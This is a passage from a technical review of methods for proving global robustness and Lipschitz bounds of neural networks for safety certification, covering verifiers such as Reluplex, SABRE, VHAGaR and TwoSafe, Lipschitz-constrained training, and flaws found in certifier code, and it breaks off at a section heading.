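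A small neighbourhood around one input leaves many ReLUs with only one possible state, which greatly reduces the work of checking local robustness. The reduction is much smaller for global robustness, because most ReLUs can be in either state over a wide domain, and the second copy of the network doubles their number. In 2017, Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with "a few dozen". Katz and colleagues also proved in the original Reluplex paper that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no exact method is fast on every network.

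Katz and colleagues suggested dividing X into regions and checking each on a different machine, which helps to a limited extent. A pair with one input on each side of a border is not wholly inside either region. If the regions only touch, the two proofs together give a limit of 2ε for such a pair, because each proof allows a difference of up to ε between one of the inputs and a point on the border. If neighbouring regions overlap by δ, every pair lies wholly inside at least one region, and the limit stays at ε.

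Wang and colleagues wrote the two-copy problem in a form that standard optimisation software accepts, a mixed-integer linear program. If z is the number that enters a ReLU and h is the number that leaves it, then

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ma, h ≤ z + M(1 − a)

Here a must be 0 or 1, and M is a constant larger than |z| can ever be. Setting a = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces h to be 0. The software can then maximise the output difference and return the smallest valid ε, whereas Reluplex only checks whether an ε chosen beforehand is valid. But every ReLU in each copy adds another such 0-or-1 variable, so the number of combinations still doubles with each ReLU.

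### Tracking the differences

A faster method has to use an over-approximation, a calculated range that certainly contains the true one but may be wider. The obvious approach of calculating ranges for each copy separately and subtracting the results works badly, because after the first layer the calculation no longer uses the fact that the two inputs were close together.

Wang and colleagues' solution, interleaved encoding, adds variables for the difference between the two copies at every neuron. Write Δz for the difference between the numbers entering a neuron's ReLU in the two copies, and Δh for the difference between the numbers leaving it. The linear part of a layer is easy, since the biases cancel and the differences pass through the same weights. For the ReLU,

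Δh = max(0, z + Δz) − max(0, z)

A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and it never rises faster than the input. So the difference in output between the two copies, Δh, lies between 0 and the difference in input, Δz, whatever z is. The method can therefore bound the difference without knowing where in the domain the two network inputs are, which is why it works over a wide domain.

If Δz can be anywhere from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the possible values of Δz and Δh form two triangles that meet at zero. Wang and colleagues enclose both between two straight lines:

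l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l)

These lines replace the ReLU's cases with linear constraints, a step called linear relaxation. The constraints also allow some differences that no ReLU could produce.

Wang and colleagues also divide the network into sub-networks two or three layers deep. They calculate ranges for one neuron at a time, using ranges already found for earlier layers, so they never solve the whole network at once. They keep the exact ReLU for the neurons where the straight lines are least accurate. The number of problems to solve grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and only the neurons treated exactly contribute to exponential growth in solving time.

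### The two-neuron example

The paper's example network is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂)

The output is max(0, h₁ − h₂), and δ is 0.1. When all three ReLUs are positive, the output equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. No other linear piece of the network is steeper, so the exact ε is 0.2.

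Treating the copies separately gives a far worse bound, too loose to be useful. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1.5, and so does the output of each copy, so the two outputs could differ by up to 1.5, which is 7.5 times too large. With straight-line approximations of the ReLUs in each copy, the paper reports a range from −2.85 to 1.5 for the difference. This looks like a mistake, since the paper also finds that each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.44, which means the outputs cannot differ by more than 1.44.

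With difference variables, the first layer gives

Δz₁ = Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ and Δz₂ = −0.5Δx₁ + Δx₂

Δz₁ and Δz₂ both lie between −0.15 and 0.15, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ do as well. Their difference therefore lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the last ReLU cannot enlarge it. Wang and colleagues obtain this range by splitting the network into sub-networks. It is too wide because it combines Δz₁ = 0.15, which requires x₂ to rise by 0.1, with Δz₂ = −0.15, which requires x₂ to fall by 0.1.

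Linear relaxation keeps Δx₁ and Δx₂ in the calculation and so avoids part of this mistake. With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, the lines give Δh₁ ≤ 0.5(Δz₁ + 0.15) and Δh₂ ≥ 0.5(Δz₂ − 0.15). Therefore

Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ 0.5(1.5Δx₁ − 0.5Δx₂) + 0.15 ≤ 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25

The last ReLU also needs a linear bound. With limits of ±0.3 on its input difference, an input difference of 0.25 gives an upper bound of 0.5(0.25 + 0.3) = 0.275 on its output difference. By symmetry, the final range is ±0.275, about 1.4 times as wide as the exact range.

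### How far interleaving scales

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001, using an ordinary four-core computer.

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Interleaved method | True ε | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
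| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

Going from 12 to 16 neurons made Reluplex about 220 times slower, close to the worst case of 2⁸ (256) times for the eight ReLUs this adds across the two copies. The mixed-integer program could handle larger networks than Reluplex, but it also failed at 64 neurons. The interleaved method took under a minute at that size, and where the true ε is known, its estimate was 13% to 40% too high.

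The larger tests used networks that read handwritten digits, with δ = 2/255. The largest had 5,824 hidden neurons and took 3.5 hours. Nobody knows the true ε for a network of this size, so Wang and colleagues attacked the images in the data set to find the largest change they could. For two of the ten outputs, they found changes of 0.519 and 0.407, while the proved limits were 1.521 and 1.175, almost three times as large. A network with 1,416 neurons took longer, 4.8 hours, but its limits were less than twice the changes they found.

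The true values lie between the attack results and the proved limits. They may be closer to the proved limits than these ratios suggest, because the attacks started only from real digits, while the proof covers every image in the domain.

A loose bound can cause a safety proof to fail even when the system is safe, because the proved bound must stay within the error the controller can tolerate. In the cruise-control study, which used the same method, a proved ε only 20% larger would have exceeded that limit.

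### Splitting on differences

RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, refines these ideas. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, RaVeN carries ranges for the differences between the copies through the network layer by layer, and uses information about each copy to tighten them. For example, if a neuron's input is negative in both copies, its output is zero in both, so the difference is zero. RaVeN is fast, but if its range is too wide to settle the question, it can't narrow it further.

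Fukuda and colleagues' SABRE (August 2026) uses a method called branch and bound. If the range is too wide, the program splits the problem into two cases, bounds each, and keeps splitting until it settles every case, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time. Verifiers for local robustness usually split on the sign of one ReLU's input. SABRE splits on the sign of a difference Δz, that is, on which copy has the larger value at that neuron. Each case then involves one triangle instead of two, and straight lines can enclose a single triangle exactly.

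On the two-neuron network, splitting on both hidden differences is enough to recover the exact answer. If Δz₁ is positive and Δz₂ is negative, then Δh₁ is at most Δz₁ and Δh₂ is at least Δz₂, so

Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 1.5Δx₁ − 0.5Δx₂ ≤ 0.2

In the other three cases the difference is at most 0.15. The overall limit is therefore 0.2, down from 0.275.

SABRE can split on every difference and still fail to prove a true property, because even a single triangle contains some differences that no actual pair of inputs produces. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete for this reason. They tested it on 817 problems, running RaVeN first and splitting only where RaVeN failed.

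| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN solved | SABRE added | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

SABRE nearly tripled the number of solved problems, but 498 of the 817 (61%) remained unsolved. The time limits were fairly short, at seven minutes for ACAS Xu, ten for the digits, and between half an hour and two hours for the colour images. The ACAS Xu problems also allowed a large input change, with δ = 0.1. If the inputs are scaled as described earlier, this lets the distance to the intruder shift by about 6,000 feet and its direction by 36 degrees.

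Splitting on differences was usually the better choice. On ACAS Xu, the two versions that split on ordinary neurons added 12 and 9 problems, against SABRE's 67. But on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they added 28 and 31, against SABRE's 23. SABRE did worst there at the smallest δ, 1/256, where the differences are already small and splitting them gains little, but it was ahead at 3/256.

Which difference the program splits first also matters. SABRE uses quantities it has already calculated to estimate how much each split would tighten the final range, and takes the most promising one. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced this rule with random choice, the number of traffic-sign problems added fell from 33 to 9.

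### The smallest safe lead

For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR (2024) to find the smallest lead above which no permitted perturbation can change a label. It encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. For a given label, it then searches for the input with the largest lead that a perturbation can still push to a different label. Any input with a larger lead keeps that label under every permitted perturbation.

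The optimisation software keeps an upper and a lower limit on the answer and narrows the gap as it runs. If it runs out of time, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee, and the lower limit shows how much tighter that guarantee could get. This is far more useful to an applicant than a result of "unknown".

VHAGaR saves time by working out in advance which copy has the larger value at a neuron. Suppose the perturbation blacks out a patch of the image. No perturbed pixel is brighter than the original, so a first-layer neuron with only positive weights on the patch cannot have a larger value in the perturbed copy. If it is at zero in the original, it is at zero in the perturbed copy too, which rules out one of the four combinations of cases. A neuron that receives no input from the patch has the same value in both copies, which rules out two. These relations often also hold in later layers.

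Before the main search, VHAGaR also attacks thousands of images at once to find label changes at high leads, which give the software a good starting point. Together, the two measures made it about 79 times faster. For a blacked-out 3×3-pixel square and a network with 550 neurons, VHAGaR found the exact answer in under a minute. After three hours, the plain mixed-integer program had only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% of the largest lead the network can give.

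Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours for each pair of labels. For changes of up to 0.05 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, analyzing the largest network took about five minutes on average, and the smallest safe lead was 25% of the maximum. The 550-neuron digit network was harder to analyze despite being smaller. The same problem took the full three hours and left the answer between 23% and 44%. The result for a similar network for pictures of clothing was slightly worse, at 30% to 59%.

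Even an exact answer may cover few real images. In the 2,077-neuron network, the most confident images in the data set reached 42% of the maximum lead, so a safe lead of 25% covers some of them. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the safe lead was 99%, so the guarantee is correct but applies to no image in the data set.

### Confidence thresholds and TwoSafe

The 2024 paper that introduced the confidence-based definition also presented the first verifier for it. The verifier gives two copies of the network to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and approximates the softmax function with straight-line pieces. According to Athavale and colleagues, it handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The approximation error grows with the number of labels and can reach 0.40 with five labels. Since confidence ranges from 0 to 1, an error of that size makes the verifier report many violations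 that don't exist.

Athavale and colleagues' new tool, TwoSafe (June 2026), follows pairs of inputs with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre and several noise terms, each of which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. For one input coordinate between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

so that x − x′ = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃. The shared term e₁ moves both inputs together across the domain, while e₂ and e₃ move them slightly apart. Athavale and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked proof, that this form covers every pair within 0.1 of each other and no other pairs. If the two inputs had no noise term in common, their difference could be anything up to 1, ten times too much.

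Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. A ReLU that could be in either state adds a new noise term for the approximation error. A third zonotope tracks the difference between the copies, much like Wang and colleagues' difference variables. At the output, TwoSafe checks whether the two copies could give different labels with enough confidence. To avoid approximating the softmax curve, it uses the fact that if a label's confidence exceeds κ, its score leads every other score by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. Some inputs with this lead have lower confidence, so the check may include more inputs than necessary, but it includes every input whose confidence exceeds κ.

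If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits a noise term instead of cutting the domain in two. Splitting e₁ in the example gives one problem for inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another for inputs from 0.45 to 1. These ranges overlap by exactly δ, so the split misses no pair at the border.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a limit of two hours per problem:

- On a particle classifier from CERN with 80 ReLUs and 16 inputs, with δ = 0.001, it proved the asymmetric property in under three seconds for thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.8 it ran out of time, although it proved the symmetric property there in 58 seconds. At 0.6 and 0.7 it proved neither.
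- On an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 ReLUs and the same δ, the asymmetric property took three minutes for a threshold of 0.99 and nearly two hours for 0.7. At 0.6 it ran out of time, but the symmetric property just made it, after almost 170,000 splits.
- On a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor values, it proved both properties within seconds for all thresholds from 0.6 up. With δ ten times larger, it proved the asymmetric property only for 0.99 and the symmetric one for 0.9 and 0.99. It found a real violation of the symmetric property at 0.6, and 0.7 and 0.8 stayed open.

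The older verifier settled none of these problems. It ran out of time or memory, or reported false violations.

The ACAS Xu result covers only a small part of the input box. The two angles cover their full ranges, but the distance covers about 8% of its range and each of the two speeds 5%, which leaves about one five-thousandth of the box. The guarantee may also be empty. If the network's confidence never exceeds 0.6 in this domain, the property holds only because it applies to no input. Athavale and colleagues searched every network for an input with enough confidence and found one for all except ACAS Xu.

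### Why the sizes are not comparable

A regulator should not rank these methods by the neuron counts in their results (9,518, 5,824, 2,077 and 500), because each count is for a different definition and they don't measure the same thing.

The proofs differ most in the input domains they cover. SABRE's network is the largest, with 9,518 neurons, but its problems cover only images within 2 to 12 brightness levels, out of 256, of one particular image. Both inputs can vary within that box, so the property does compare two runs, but the box is far smaller than the whole domain. The activity-recognition network is much smaller, but its proof covers the full range of all 561 inputs.

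Wang and colleagues' program always returns some limit ε, though it may be loose, whereas TwoSafe has to prove or refute a fixed statement and may do neither. A high confidence threshold makes that statement easier to prove because it exempts more inputs.

The activity-recognition network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which they had found to help with other kinds of proof. This may also help explain why TwoSafe needed no splits for any property it proved about that network.

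A better measure of difficulty is probably the number of ReLUs whose state the program cannot determine in advance. Fukuda and colleagues ran 45 problems several times, keeping the networks the same size but changing how many of the inputs the perturbation could affect. When it could affect an eighth of the inputs, an average of 17 out of 2,068 ReLUs were undetermined, and SABRE solved 41 problems. When it could affect all of them, the average was 406, and SABRE solved 24. This helps when a machine has one noisy sensor and several precise ones, provided the applicant sets a separate δ for each input.

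### When the answer is "unknown"

An inconclusive result gives an applicant no evidence for or against the network. In the 5,824-neuron digit network, attacks changed the first output by 0.519, and the proved limit was 1.521. The network therefore fails a requirement of ε = 0.4, with the attack as the counterexample, and passes a requirement of ε = 1.6. At ε = 1 the result is inconclusive, and it would be wrong to report that "no violation was found" as if that were a weaker kind of proof.

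A complete method that ran out of time would eventually reach an answer if it kept running, although even at 64 neurons this may take too long. An incomplete method may never reach one. The applicant should therefore tell the regulator which kind of method was used and how much of the domain it left unresolved.

Partial results can still be useful if the program works region by region. If it proves the property on 95% of the domain, the applicant can concentrate tests on the remaining 5%, or exclude those regions from the ODD and have a monitor switch to a backup whenever an input falls there. Either option is better than spreading the same number of tests evenly over the whole domain.

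A more questionable approach is to adjust the property until the proof succeeds. On the activity-recognition network, TwoSafe could not settle the property for a threshold of 0.7 with δ = 0.01, but proved it in under two seconds with δ = 0.001. If the real sensors err by 0.01, the second proof does not cover those errors. In objective LM-02, EASA asks applicants to define acceptable levels of stability at the planning stage, which should make such adjustments easier to spot.

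### Compared with networks in use

Some networks in real use are already small enough for these proofs. Athavale and colleagues describe two as actively deployed, the CERN classifier on fast electronics and the activity-recognition network on wearable devices. Such hardware has little memory or power to spare, so the networks have to be small anyway. Neither network controls an aircraft, but many controllers have similar limits.

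ACAS Xu is harder, but may still be feasible. TwoSafe took just under two hours, at a threshold of 0.7, for a five-thousandth of one network's domain. If the rest were no harder, the whole network would take about a year on the same machine, and all 45 networks would take 48 years, or under three weeks on a thousand such machines. This estimate is optimistic, because the box contains only distant intruders and the difficult decisions concern close ones. The proofs would also leave out the jumps between networks, and they might be empty. Still, a few weeks on a large computing cluster would be reasonable for a system that prevents collisions, given that certification takes years.

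Camera networks are much larger. If the first layer of a network applies 64 filters at half resolution to an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, it has 33 million ReLUs, more than 5,000 times as many as Wang and colleagues' entire largest network. Their proved limits were already nearly three times what they could find with attacks, and approximation errors can grow with each further layer. Faster computers alone will not close this gap. A developer who wants a global proof for a perception network will probably have to design and train the network with the proof in mind.

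## Networks built to have a known bound

A developer can design and train a network so that its bound is easy to calculate. The simplest bound depends only on the weights of each layer and holds for every input. Ordinary training usually leaves this bound far too high to be useful, so the developer has to train the network in a way that lowers it.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose two inputs x and x′ enter a layer with weights W and bias b. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the bias and leaves W(x − x′). No coordinate of x − x′ is larger than ‖x − x′‖∞, so each row of W can produce a difference of at most the sum of its absolute weights times ‖x − x′‖∞. If ‖W‖, the norm of the layer, is the largest of these row sums, then

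‖(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b)‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x − x′‖∞

A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the limit still holds after it. The next layer can enlarge the difference by at most its own norm, and so on to the output. For a network with k hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ₊₁‖

and this product times δ is a valid ε for the whole domain.

The two-neuron network from the previous section is

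relu(relu(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − relu(−0.5x₁ + x₂))

Its first layer has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the absolute weights in each row add up to 1.5. Its second layer has the single row (1, −1), whose absolute weights add up to 2. The product of these sums is 3, so δ = 0.1 gives ε = 0.3, whereas the exact value is 0.2. Splitting the network into sub-networks also gave 0.3 earlier, because both calculations assume that the two neurons can move by their full 0.15 in opposite directions.

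### Why the gap grows with depth

Each further layer adds another assumption of this kind, and the errors multiply. If a network stacks ten copies of the first layer above, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU positive, its true Lipschitz constant is about 3.3, but the product is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

The bound can be much looser for trained networks. Leino and colleagues calculated a product of around ten million for an ordinary network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs, but the steepest slopes they found near the test images averaged about 96.

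Part of the problem is the maximum norm. Most work on these networks uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The norm of a layer is then its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The first layer of the example turns every vector through the same angle and lengthens it by a factor of 1.118, so the product for the ten copies, about 3.05, is exactly right. An orthogonal matrix turns or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its norm is 1, and the product stays at 1 however many such matrices a network contains.

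Tighter calculations account for how neighbouring layers interact, but they require far more computation. The most accurate ones solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, with one constraint for the entire network. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) report that training methods based on such programs scale poorly, and they split the constraint into smaller ones for each layer.

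### Training with an abstain output

Leino and colleagues keep the cheap product and change the training. Their network has the extra output ⊥, "no answer", described earlier. For each input, it works as follows:

1. The network computes its ordinary scores y₁, …, yₙ. Let j be the label with the highest score.
2. The product of the layer norms gives a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ for each score.
3. The score for ⊥ is the highest that any rival could reach relative to j after an input change of up to r: the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r over all i other than j.
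4. If yⱼ is higher than the score for ⊥, no change of up to r can alter the label, and the network returns j. Otherwise it abstains.

Setting r to δ/2 makes the network globally robust for δ. For the braking car, both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 20, so with δ = 0.01 the higher score must exceed the other by more than 40 × 0.005 = 0.2. This gives the strip from 0.52 to 0.53 described earlier.

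For training, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as an extra label that is never the right answer. Ordinary training then penalises the network for abstaining as well as for being wrong. Since the score for ⊥ depends on the weights through Kᵢ and Kⱼ, training can reduce the penalty either by widening the right label's lead or by making the network less steep. On CIFAR-10, training this way lowered the bound from around ten million to 15.8. A search found slopes of up to 11.0, so the new bound was at most 44% too high.

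The norms are fixed once training ends, so checking an answer takes barely longer than computing it. Leino and colleagues checked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. An earlier method that computes a separate local bound for each image took 5.8 seconds and proved fewer images robust, even though local bounds can be tighter.

The accuracy lost depends on the task. In this table, the radius is the largest Euclidean change r, and "Proved" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly without abstaining.

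| Images | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, abstain training | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The fourth column is calculated without the ⊥ output. On CIFAR-10, the network would have labelled another 18.6% of the images correctly if it had not abstained on them. In a vehicle, each of these abstentions would trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

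Leino and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a global bound can certify robustness wherever local bounds can. If local Lipschitz bounds can prove a network robust at a finite set of points, then some other function gives the same labels at those points and has a global bound small enough to prove it robust at all of them. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function, and training on photographs evidently did not.

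### GROCET: a bound that training can reduce

A controller that outputs a number cannot abstain between labels, so its developer needs to reduce ε itself. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GROCET, which does this by extending the interleaved method of the previous section. GROCET still tracks the differences between the two copies of the network, but replaces the optimisation problems with matrix calculations that run on a graphics processor.

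GROCET starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each ReLU by the straight lines that enclose its possible differences. It ends with two linear limits on the change in output:

A·Δx + b ≤ F(x + Δx) − F(x) ≤ C·Δx + d

Each coordinate of Δx lies between −δ and δ, so the largest possible value on the right is δ times the sum of the absolute values of C's entries, plus d. The left side gives the smallest possible value in the same way. For the two-neuron network, the result is ±0.25, between the exact ±0.2 and the ±0.3 from the product.

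Every step in calculating the range is a formula in the weights, so a training program can calculate how a small change to any weight affects the range. GROCET adds the width of the range, times a chosen factor, to the usual training penalty. This extra term doesn't depend on which training examples the program is using, because the bound covers all inputs. After training, GROCET can tighten the bound further by splitting on the signs of differences, as SABRE later did.

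On a digit network with 3,872 neurons, this training raised test accuracy from 95.8% to 96.9% and left the bounds much the same. On a CIFAR-10 network with 10,816 neurons, the bound on the first output fell from 848 to 55.8 for δ = 0.001, but test accuracy also fell, from 75.6% to 69.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused much of this loss, since accuracy on the training images rose from 71% to 88%. They had replaced the original network's penalty on large weights with the robustness penalty, and keeping both might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

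A bound of 55.8 is still very loose. Attacks on the original network changed that output by only about 1.1, roughly 750 times less than its proved bound of 848. For the smaller and shallower digit networks, the proved bound was only 1.3 to 2.7 times the change that attacks produced. GROCET greatly reduces large bounds, but on deep networks they are still too large for an error budget like the one in the cruise-control study.

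Training with a tighter bound does not always give better results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reviews training for local robustness and reports that crude ranges consistently work better than tighter linear ones. One explanation it cites is that tighter bounds make the training penalty less smooth and so harder to reduce. This may also be why the simple product has continued to work so well.

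### The best networks in 2025 and 2026

The leading networks of this kind have layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so L is 1 by design. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to build them. A training penalty can push each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, but makes it only approximately orthogonal. A formula can instead turn any matrix of free parameters into one with a norm of at most 1, and training adjusts the free parameters. Training can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

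Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the networks in *LipNeXt* by moving between orthogonal matrices, which let them use up to two billion parameters. They replaced convolutions with shifts of parts of the image data, because they proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. In many of the units, they also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of negative numbers that a ReLU would set to zero.

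This table compares their results with those of BRONet, a leading network from 2025, and with abstain training. All the proved figures are for a radius of 36/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 proved | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain training (2021) | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

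The two newer networks were also trained on artificially generated images, except for LipNeXt on ImageNet. Between 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose faster than the share of images proved robust, and closing the gap may take more data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to the proved share on CIFAR-10.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A radius of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 levels out of 255, but if all change equally, each can move by only about 0.65 of a level. The cruise-control study needed a guarantee for changes of two levels in every value, which for a CIFAR-10 image would take a radius of 111/255. At 108/255, LipNeXt's proved share on CIFAR-10 is 55.8%. That figure may understate its robustness to faint camera noise, because a Euclidean guarantee also covers large changes to a few pixels.

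Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) adjusts this trade-off through the temperature, a single number in the training penalty, for networks that label every pixel of an image. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained without generated images, an older design called AOL has an accuracy of only 71.6% on CIFAR-10 but a proved share of 49.0% at 108/255, while the larger LipNeXt network has an accuracy of 85.0% and a proved share of 43.3%. Neither is better in general, so an applicant should choose the radius based on the sensor's real errors before comparing networks.

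This approach also restricts the architecture. Attention layers, which many recent vision networks use, have no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded. Researchers have built substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no network with attention that has been proved robust at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Errors in the checking code

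A guarantee of this kind can be trusted only if the program that calculates the norms and compares the scores is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had published and showed how to exploit them.

The most serious flaw affected networks with small weights. The code repeatedly rescales a vector by dividing it by its length, adding a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the length is far below a billionth, the addition shrinks the vector at every step, and the code reports a norm that is much too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network computes the same function. The code then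 reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

Another flaw was that the code, when comparing the winning label with the other labels, left out any whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no labels remained to compare, and the code reported the answer as robust at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third flaw was that rounding made the code report a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights.

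Even without these flaws, the method could give false guarantees, because its code can underestimate spectral norms. The code uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW and measures how much W lengthens the result. W cannot lengthen any vector by a factor greater than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below and is too low if the iteration stops early. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces the matrix W by WᵀW. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the resulting matrix's norm, and undoes the squaring with further square roots.

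A layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has a norm of exactly 2. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

With the starting vector (0, 1), power iteration would return 1 at every step. A random starting vector is very unlikely to cause this, but a robustness proof requires certainty.

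### What the verified checker proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new checker in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. Their proof covers the code that calculates the norms, multiplies them into Lipschitz bounds, and checks each answer. If the checker accepts an answer, no input within the stated radius can receive a different label. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors.

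The checker accepts nearly as many answers as the unverified code. On a digit network at a radius of 0.3, it accepted the answers for 95.74% of the test images, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified code. Calculating the bounds was slow because the checker works with exact fractions. It took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, checking each answer took about 8 milliseconds.

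The proof applies to fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which excludes the convolutional networks that gave the best results above. It also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. The checker's arithmetic is exact, but a network in a vehicle uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits, and the proof does not cover that rounding.

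### Rounding in the network

The gap matters in principle because a rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two almost identical inputs can round to different values, and their outputs then differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this could make the verified checker give false guarantees. He found false guarantees for all three of its networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the normal radii, he searched for ordinary images that contradicted an accepted answer and found none.

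An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect at the output. The two almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but adding numbers that large in 32-bit arithmetic leaves rounding errors about a million times bigger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the checker still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those accepted images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. He found 370 such cases on a CIFAR-10 network with the same modification.

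His solution leaves the Lipschitz bound alone and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The winning label now has to lead each rival by more than

L × r + E

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead over that rival. E limits the total rounding error in the lead, both at the input being checked and at the worst input within r of it. Murray calculates E layer by layer, since each layer can enlarge the errors it receives and adds new ones. He checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code without a proof.

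For 32-bit arithmetic, the share of accepted images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on the digit network and from 46.12% to 18.90% on the CIFAR-10 network. Murray attributes the larger loss to the CIFAR-10 task, because its inputs are large compared with the radius and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring the actual errors raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

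The LipNeXt results do not include such an allowance. Hu and colleagues trained the networks in a 16-bit format, using an approximation that keeps the matrices only nearly orthogonal, and applied an exact correction after each pass through the training data. A 32-block LipNeXt network multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times, so small deviations could add up. If each matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, L could be 10% higher than assumed. Before relying on the bound, an applicant should recalculate the norms from the final weights with a method that never underestimates them.

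### Quantisation after the proof

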